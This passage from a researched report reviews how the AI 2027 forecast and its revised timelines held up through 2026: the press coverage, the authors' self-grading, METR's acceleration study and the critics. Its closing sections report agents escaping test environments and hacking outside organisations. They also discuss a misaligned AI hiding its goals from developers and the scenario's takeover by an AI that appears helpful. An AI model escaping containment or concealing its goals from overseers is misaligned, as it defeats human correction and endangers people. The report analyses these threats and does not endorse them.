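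Officials also rejected the idea that AGI was near. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a newsletter post introducing a set of interviews for *MIT Technology Review* in December 2025, quotes Krishnan calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, the administration's AI and crypto czar, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Kokotajlo called their remarks "deranged and/or dishonest" and thought AI policy was getting worse. Two of the government's main AI advisers would be unlikely to dismiss the idea if they had built their policy on it.

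It is easier to defend the narrower claim that officials ignored the scenario's warning about misalignment but still took from it a sense that the United States must beat China to something enormous. Vance had read it and worried about falling behind China. But Marcus cited no order, speech or official document that drew on AI 2027.

Marcus returned to the subject in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, where he argued that the main effect of the warnings had been to make AI companies more powerful than they deserved to be. He wrote that the government "eventually started to believe" the warnings and tried to seize the technology. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the government had already built its whole policy on them in 2025.

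### Did the podcasts refuse a rebuttal?

Marcus named four podcasts: *All-In*, *Hard Fork*, Patel's and Lex Fridman's. He wrote that "those guys refused to allow me to voice a rebuttal", and that they had acknowledged very little dissent. The claim that they refused may be true. Marcus would know whether he asked, but he published no correspondence, and there is no known confirmation from the hosts or anyone else. He would also have had trouble telling a refusal from a failure to reply.

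The second part is wrong for at least three of the four. Patel spent much of his April interview arguing with Kokotajlo and Alexander about the intelligence explosion. Roose, who co-hosts *Hard Fork*, had expressed doubts in his column the day the forecast was released. *All-In* did have a link to the White House through Sacks, one of its hosts, but he thought the doomers were wrong.

Marcus's complaint about who got to speak was still reasonable, because a sceptical host hearing the argument for the first time cannot replace a critic who has prepared a case. Marcus did debate Kokotajlo in June 2025, but on *Machine Learning Street Talk*, which is not one of the shows he named. Patel did not put Kokotajlo opposite Erdil, who expects slower progress, until November 2026, nearly twenty months after the scenario's launch.

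### The model of 31 December

On the last day of 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the simulation that titotal had criticised with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which covers the path from today's AI to superintelligence in three stages. In the first, it extends METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete until AI can do all of a company's coding. In the second, AI acquires the research taste of the best human researchers. In the third, AI improves itself without human help, and the model estimates whether that process speeds up or peters out.

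The new model's first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. This is somewhat easier to reach than the superhuman coder, the milestone used in April 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder as late 2029 and Lifland's as 2032. The table above lists their January 2026 medians for AGI. Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year and a 60 per cent chance within three years, but no single date.

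To compare the two models, the AI Futures Project also ran the new one for the old milestone. With each of Lifland's inputs set to its median, the simpler method of April 2025 put the superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model put it in December 2031. The five-year delay came from four changes:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps less with research before it can do all the coding | About 2 years |
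| New estimates, mostly of how fast task lengths grow | About 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| A limit on computing power for experiments | About 1 year |

The first change includes fixes for the poor treatment of diminishing returns in software research and the mistake in the code, both of which critics had found earlier in the year.

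Only about seven months of the five-year delay came from AI making slower progress on METR's tasks than Lifland had expected. The rest came mainly from the forecasters correcting or rethinking their own assumptions. Most of the delay therefore showed that the April model had been too fast from the start, which reflects worse on the model than slower AI progress would have. It was little evidence of how AI was progressing, though a reader who saw that the forecast had slipped would naturally suppose that AI had fallen short of expectations.

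Kokotajlo accepted the later dates somewhat reluctantly, because his intuition was still that events would follow the sequence in AI 2027, perhaps a year or two later and with the leading company less far ahead. He thought this intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model. His late 2029 date for the automated coder also depended on the old assumption that task lengths grow faster than exponentially. With steady exponential growth and his other inputs unchanged, the date moved to 2034, or to 2030 if task lengths kept doubling every four months as they recently had.

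Both forecasters remained very uncertain. Lifland gave the automated coder a 10 per cent chance of arriving by the middle of 2027 and a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2085. Kokotajlo gave a 9 per cent chance of things "going crazy" before the end of 2026 and a 6 per cent chance of there still being no AGI in 2050.

The new model also predicted a slower intelligence explosion, which matters more to the plot of AI 2027 than starting a few years late but got much less attention than the dates. In AI 2027, superintelligence comes nine months after the superhuman coder. In the new model's central case, if better research taste were the only thing driving progress, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20 per cent longer than the one before, whereas in the old model each doubling took about 30 per cent less time. The new model still gave a 38 per cent chance to a takeoff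 at least as fast as the old model's median, so the authors still thought the story's pace possible, but no longer considered it the central case.

### The January headlines

On 2 January 2026 the American business magazine *Inc.* ran a story by Leila Sheridan under the headline claim that an AI expert had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027 and was now changing his timeline. Kokotajlo had changed his timeline, but the rest of the headline was wrong. In the scenario the deaths come in 2030, and in only one of the two endings. The year 2027 was also a mode, meaning the single most likely year in the forecast.

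Four days later *The Guardian* published a report by Aisha Down, headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". This headline was better, because Kokotajlo's median had moved later and the word "possible" was accurate. But the new model forecasts AI capabilities and gives no date for the destruction of humanity. The *Daily Mirror* did worst. It promised to reveal "exactly how long is left", although the forecasters' range for the automated coder alone covered more than half a century.

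These were all news stories, not opinion columns, and the AI Futures Project objected to them in its January post. It accused *The Guardian*, *Inc.* and the *Mirror* of implying that the team had been confident of 2027. It also said that *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Mirror* had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a different statistic from the new model, and had presented Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view.

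That number came from the model's website, which by default displayed the dates the model produced with each of Lifland's inputs set to its median. The result can differ a lot from the median of the forecast. Suppose a project has two independent stages, each with a 60 per cent chance of taking 2 years and a 40 per cent chance of taking 20. The median for each stage is 2 years, so the median inputs give a total of 4. But the chance that both stages take 2 years is only 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent, and the median total is 22 years.

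A date of 2034 for superintelligence circulated in January as Kokotajlo's forecast, and it probably came from this display. His median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, but comparing 2034 with the scenario's December 2027 would make the change look like more than six years.

The authors are partly to blame. They admitted that they had not reported their old medians or new mode very prominently, and they changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default. The website had stated whose settings it used, but a reporter looking for the lead author's view would reasonably expect to find it on the front page. In a comment on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, they said they had written to each publication's contact address. One publication replied and denied that its article contained any errors.

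### Whether the date matters

Steven Novella, a neurologist at Yale and a prominent scientific sceptic, thought the argument about dates was minor. In *The AI 2027 Scenario*, a blog post of 22 January, Novella (2026) called the story a "sci-fi worst-case scenario" and did not think it likely, but he found each of its basic elements plausible. He wrote that AI programs were already lying to and manipulating their users, that companies were moving fast to stay ahead of their competitors, and that governments were letting them. He suggested that readers who objected to the timeline add 20 years, and asked whether that made them feel much better.

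These views are consistent, because a story with many steps can be unlikely even if each step is likely. Novella was less reliable on the authors' intent. He wrote that they were not necessarily making a hard prediction, but AI 2027 gives predictive accuracy as the goal in its foreword.

Most of the people who spoke to *MIT Technology Review* in December said their own timelines had lengthened slightly over the past year. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought that AGI arriving at any time in the next 30 years would justify having many people work on the problem now.

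But twenty extra years would let people do much more, and Novella half conceded this when he wrote that the time available does matter. He wanted something like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, requiring AI never to deceive, conceal or do harm, though he admitted that real rules would have to be far more technical. He also wanted regulation and an international effort. Governments and researchers might manage much of this by the late 2040s but would have very little chance of doing so by the end of 2027.

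## February to December 2026: the forecast scored and reappraised

On 12 February 2026, five weeks after the headlines about a delay, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025. They estimated events were moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. By November they and their colleagues were forecasting an intelligence explosion in 2027 after all.

### The authors mark their own predictions

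Lifland and Kokotajlo scored each numerical prediction by how fast the real figure had moved compared with the scenario. A score of 1 meant that it had kept up, and 0.5 meant that it had moved half as fast. They then averaged the scores across categories of prediction, which gave an overall pace of between 58 and 66 per cent of the scenario's, depending on the type of average.

A pace can be turned into dates with some simple arithmetic. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, a year that starts 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after it. At 65 per cent of the pace, 21 months become 21 ÷ 0.65, or about 32, and 33 months become about 51. Counting from April 2025, the takeoff would start in December 2027 and finish in mid-2029. Other paces give these dates:

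| Pace compared with AI 2027 | Takeoff starts | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the takeoff somewhat later than in the first row, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they thought AI companies' computing power and staff would grow more slowly.

The worst miss among the test scores was on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real faults in software. AI 2027 had predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.

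Lifland and Kokotajlo showed little sign of being generous when they scored their own forecast. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post by an outsider, credited Claude Opus 4.1 with 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified in August 2025 and called the scenario's prediction remarkably close. Lifland and Kokotajlo used 74.5 per cent for the same model. The higher score probably came from letting the model make several attempts at each problem.

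The larger weakness is that the result depends on choices that only the AI Futures Project could make. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead of the categories would have given a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The AI Futures Project rejected this method because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considered less informative than what AI can do. That reason is sensible, and the decision lowered the score. But the same evidence can support any pace from 58 to 84 per cent, which would put the start of the takeoff anywhere from May 2027 to April 2028.

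The length of tasks that AI can complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of the April 2025 simulation, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the mistaken graph that the authors had circulated. A reader who had relied on the graph could reasonably say that the prediction had failed.

AI's contribution to research was the hardest item to score, although the intelligence explosion depends on it more than on anything else. It scored only 17 per cent. In a reply on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters said this was mostly because the team had revised its estimate of the starting level, and admitted being unsure how to handle the revision in the calculation. The team wrote AI 2027 before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. After reading the study, the team lowered its estimate for early 2025, so its new estimate for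 late 2025 was about the same as its original starting level. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it really wished it had better estimates.

In July 2026 the team added a note that, with more data, the overall pace looked more like 75 per cent. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which the AI Futures Project published in August, widened this to 70–90 per cent. By then the forecasters had dropped the mid-2025 test scores from the calculation, including the miss on SWE-bench Verified. Part of the apparent improvement since February may come from this change, although dropping expired predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace.

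### What the scenario got wrong about politics

The forecast scored higher on its qualitative predictions, though some of them were easy. The AI Futures Project conceded that its description of how companies train models was already true when it published the scenario. Its prediction that coding agents would work more like employees than assistants seemed fairly accurate.

The scenario was less accurate on politics and competition. In it, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, but the forecasters put the real gap between the top American companies at two months or less. The scenario also has China pooling its AI research around one company in mid-2026, but in August the forecasters saw no sign of this. Their biggest error was in predicting how much AI would matter to the public. The survey they had chosen showed no rise, though they thought AI had obviously become more prominent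 and the survey was a poor measure.

These errors affect the endings more than the missed test scores do. In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 because a single Chinese rival is two months behind. The slowdown ending depends on one American company being far enough ahead to absorb the others. If several American companies were almost level, the committee's decision would bind only one of them. A forecaster could therefore predict the pace of AI correctly and still know little about the outcome.

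### Benjamin Todd's comparison of forecasters

Most arguments about the scenario's accuracy had compared it with events. In a newsletter essay of 24 October, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared it with other people's forecasts, and included his own predictions among the failures. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, the nonprofit behind the most popular video about AI 2027.

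He concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated how fast AI would progress over the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, did worst. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Those who were too optimistic were mostly the heads of AI companies, and he thought that a reader who took their promises of "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

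Some forecasts were far too low. In August 2025 Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. AI had scored 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Even AI 2027 underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be making $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was making around $65 billion.

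Todd called the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. For its overall pace, he cited the AI Futures Project's range of 70 to 90 per cent, which was the forecasters' assessment of their own work. The revenue comparison is better evidence because outsiders can check it. He also observed that AI had not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, just as he and most other forecasters had expected. Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected this too.

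### The forecasts move earlier again

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. New models had kept up the fast growth since 2024 in the length of tasks that AI could complete. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for this length from five and a half months to four, which follows METR's measurements fairly closely. He also cut the task length he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one, but this was mostly a judgement about one model, Claude Opus 4.6, which had impressed him.

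In August the team added a method that relied less on such judgements. It estimates how much AI speeds up programmers, subtracts 1 (since a speed-up of 1 means no help), and assumes that the remainder keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that the current speed-up was 2, that AI could replace all the programmers when it reached 20, and that the doubling time was five months. The remainder would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in the spring of 2028.

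The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. A METR study had found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Starting at 1.2, the same calculation gives a wait of 33 months, ending in 2029. Anthropic's employees had reported an average speed-up of 4 in April. With that figure and a doubling time of three and a half months, the wait is about nine months.

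Kokotajlo was struck that this method, a second one using company revenue, and the old one using task length all gave roughly the same date, and he took this as some reason for more confidence. The agreement is fairly weak evidence, because he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the team conceded that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

With its August update, the team also made clear that its dates now assumed AI would progress as fast as was technically feasible. It had previously implied that they allowed for government intervention and other deliberate delays, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. Comparisons between medians from different months, including those in January's headlines, are therefore less exact than they look.

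### *AI 2040* and a change of role

In July, between these two updates, the AI Futures Project published its policy proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In it, the United States and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion and check that each other's companies comply, which delays superintelligence until 2040.

Rodriguez and Cox summarised the plan as having four principles: buy time, make AI research completely transparent, spread AI widely, and keep the progress reversible. The last principle matters because if the agreement collapsed after several years, both countries would have far more computing power than when they signed it, and any race would go even faster. Data centres built under the deal would therefore have to be destroyed. Kokotajlo's team thought verification was feasible because about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that a country could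 declare. Monitoring equipment might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

The team gave the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of being adopted. Kokotajlo put the risk of total catastrophe at around 15 per cent even if it was adopted. In August he told Lawfare that the scenario should have included serious American regulation before the deal with China, because a working system at home would make a treaty easier to negotiate.

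Nitasha Tiku of the *Washington Post* and Ashley Gold of Axios wrote news stories about *AI 2040*. Interviewers who discussed it treated its authors as people with a policy to defend. Kevin Frazier, who had questioned Kokotajlo and Lifland about their method in 2025, now praised their humility in working through how a proposal might fail, and said he would set his law students a similar exercise.

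Critics had a better argument than in 2025 once the forecasters published a regulatory programme. Brian Chau had accused them of selling regulation when AI 2027 contained no such programme. People who want a long pause have a reason to find early dates persuasive. But the forecasters had spent most of 2025 moving their dates later, which did not help the case for urgent action.

The new title risked the same confusion as the old one, because a reader who knew only the two titles might think the team had moved its forecast from 2027 to 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 if governments follow the plan and in 2030 if they don't. The earlier year was the median estimate of Thomas Larsen, who led the project. Kokotajlo told Frazier that 2030 was rather late by his own estimate, and that the team wanted to use different years in its scenarios because it was uncertain.

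### November: "in 2027 After All"

On 5 November METR published a study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the study, examining internal data on models, computing power and staff and interviewing roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute could not explain this, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

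Five days later Lifland and colleagues announced that the intelligence explosion looked likely to happen in 2027 after all. All of them now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive that year. They put the chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest of the group, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50 per cent.

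METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling in proportional terms, it speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, the figure the forecasters used. They calculated that this was five months ahead of AI 2027. In August, the chance of so large a speed-up by November had been less than 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

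They then estimated the date of the superhuman researcher in several ways:

| Method | Median or predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per unit of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |
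| Keep only the runs of the existing model that reach a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026 | February 2027 |

AI 2027 had put this milestone in August 2027, close to the middle of the table. Several of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its employees report, so they are not fully independent. The earliest date is the least convincing because it comes from a model that had given the present situation a very low probability, and it uses only the few runs in which that situation occurred. The forecasters looked for what was wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusion.

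The forecast also depends on companies and governments not deliberately slowing AI research, though Lifland and colleagues urged them to slow it. If they take the advice and 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, the date alone will not show whether the forecast was right. To score it, someone would have to estimate how fast research would have gone without the slowdown.

### How much METR's report can support

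Outsiders could not fully check the forecast's main piece of evidence. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but it added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

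Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the test results, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If AI still caused 80 per cent of the change, an acceleration of 1.4 would mean AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.3 instead of 1.7. Much of the evidence also concerned tasks with clear answers. Lorica still considered the central finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

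Little of this uncertainty appeared in the headlines. In January the press had described the team's 2027 date as a prediction that had slipped. Two weeks after METR published, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, a news feature for the military affairs site Defense One, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Most readers could not easily see why the date had slipped or why it was back in the news.

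Commentators who followed AI closely were more careful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the forecasters were moving in the right direction, but he put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it was only a possibility. He also asked why anyone had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress for months. He advised having a plan that would work if the crucial events came in 2027 and would not fail if they took longer.

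Another objection concerns what happens after AI takes over AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first endorsed METR's findings but grown less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. People who expect slow progress usually argue that an automated AI researcher would still struggle to gather data about other kinds of work. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli also thought that more computing power for experiments had probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration, and METR had ruled out only the computing power used for training as a cause.

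### Erdil's dissent

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, made a related case in his November discussion with Kokotajlo. His main doubt was about a software-only singularity. In this scenario, AI systems have fixed computing power and roughly fixed data from the outside world, but learn to use both so much better that research speeds up many times over before the improvements run out. Erdil told Patel that the evidence did not justify much confidence in this, and gave it a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years.

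His median forecast for the automation of all work was 2040, but he expected that by the end of 2027 AI would beat any video game sold on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Though he was a sceptic, his forecast for the next year was more ambitious than many that enthusiasts had made in early 2025.

Patel introduced the episode by writing that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year". Kokotajlo was more cautious in his opening answer. He thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress would probably then speed up a lot, though he was uncertain about that too. Patel was well informed, but he still made the forecast sound more certain than it was, as columnists had eighteen months earlier when they mistook Kokotajlo's most likely year for his median. Kokotajlo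 also corrected Patel's description of him as someone who thought AI would probably kill everyone within a few years. He claimed instead that people would probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless the companies slowed down substantially.

### The essayists of the autumn

Roose, Douthat and their former *Times* podcast colleague Ezra Klein do not appear to have returned to AI 2027 by name in any column from the autumn of 2026. Roose had, however, published *The AGI Chronicles*, a book about the race to build superintelligence, and he discusses the year with David Remnick, the editor of *The New Yorker*, in WNYC's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash*.

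The clearest reappraisal came from the philosopher Dan Williams in a newsletter essay, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026). He linked to AI 2027 as his example of the belief that AI will soon automate AI research. He separated that belief from two others, that superintelligence will quickly follow and that it will transform the world almost at once. He pointed out that each belief combines a claim about direction with a claim about speed and scale. He thought it would be wrong to dismiss the people who hold these views as charlatans, and cited the forecasting record that Collier had examined with Kokotajlo. Separating direction from speed helps in judging the coverage of 2025, because several critics had treated doubts about the scenario's speed as if they were evidence against its direction.

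Other essayists remained sceptical. In September, Naam (2026) argued against the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, but he wrote before METR published its report. Pinker (2026) distinguished AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, an essay for the magazine *Quillette*.

### The claims of 2025 against events

Chau's statement in April 2025 that AI progress was slowing has turned out to be wrong. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared several curves on four measures of AI ability by how well they predicted held-back data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of models trained to reason before they answer. The post *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of tasks recent models can complete was doubling about every three and a half months, or growing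 roughly tenfold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the old rate of one doubling every seven months.

Chau may still be right in his broader argument that discoveries in any field eventually become rare, but he was wrong to claim that AI had already passed the middle of its S-curve.

Marcus misjudged AI's progress in mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast great progress in the field, which Marcus called "pure fantasy". According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of unsolved questions, in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Marcus had less excuse than most for this error, because he had already accepted in his critique of AI 2027 that training on computer-generated data works for mathematics.

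Marcus's doubts about agents have held up better. He had listed reliable agents among the unlikely developments that AI 2027 needed. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* shows that agents have advanced a long way in software, but unevenly. On software tasks that are easy to check, AI could handle work about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, at a 50 per cent success rate. The researcher who wrote the paper had expected a gap of about four times and admitted the error. On tasks picked at random from inside AI companies, AI could handle work only a half to a third as long as on METR's. The gap between easily checked work and ordinary work was therefore about 40 to 60 times. Marcus had predicted that kind of gap, although he had not expected AI to do so well on easily checked work.

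There is also some early evidence on research taste, the skill that most affects the scenario's dates. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project reported in August that, in preliminary results from a group called P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at it. This counts against the view that AI could learn taste only from many years of slow experiments. But the test used tasks whose results can be verified, so it doesn't resolve Marcus's main doubt.

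Roose's remark that AI tools could barely order a burrito was fair in April 2025, and the AI Futures Project judged AI 2027's own burrito line correct when it scored the forecast. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, but such agents struggled to attract users. By August 2026 the worry was very different. When Frazier interviewed Kokotajlo that month, he mentioned that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their test environments in July and hacked into outside organisations, which their developers had not intended.

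### Why the takeover remains untested

All of this evidence concerns how capable AI is and how quickly it improves. The scenario's most frightening claim is that very capable AI will turn on people, and good marks for its predictions about revenue or coding do little to support that claim. One reader of the February grading complained that nobody can grade the statement that a model is aligned "until something goes properly wrong".

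The authors were never confident about the goals they gave the AIs in their story. Lifland told AXRP in August 2026 that Agent-4's successors come to value power, resources and other things useful for almost any purpose for their own sake. As far as he could remember, the team had given this outcome a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. He added that any single guess about an AI's exact goals would probably be wrong. The overall risk of an AI takeover could still be high, since many other goals might also lead to one.

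Kokotajlo argued on Rodriguez and Cox's podcast that ordinary testing might never settle whether an AI is safe. A clever AI with the wrong goals might realise that its developers would correct it, and hide the problem until it no longer needed to. People would then see good behaviour whether the AI was safe or dangerous. He and Erdil disagreed about how reassuring it is that current models mostly seem nice. Erdil can point to a growing record of good behaviour, but if Kokotajlo is right, that record is weak evidence however long it gets.

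Bad behaviour by AI agents is more informative than good behaviour. The escapes of July 2026 show that agents can do serious things their developers did not intend, as AI 2027 predicted in general terms, but not that an AI is secretly planning over several years to replace humanity. In the scenario's race ending, Agent-4 and its successors appear helpful until mid-2030, so people who believe that ending will have no reason to give it up if 2027 and 2028 pass without a disaster.
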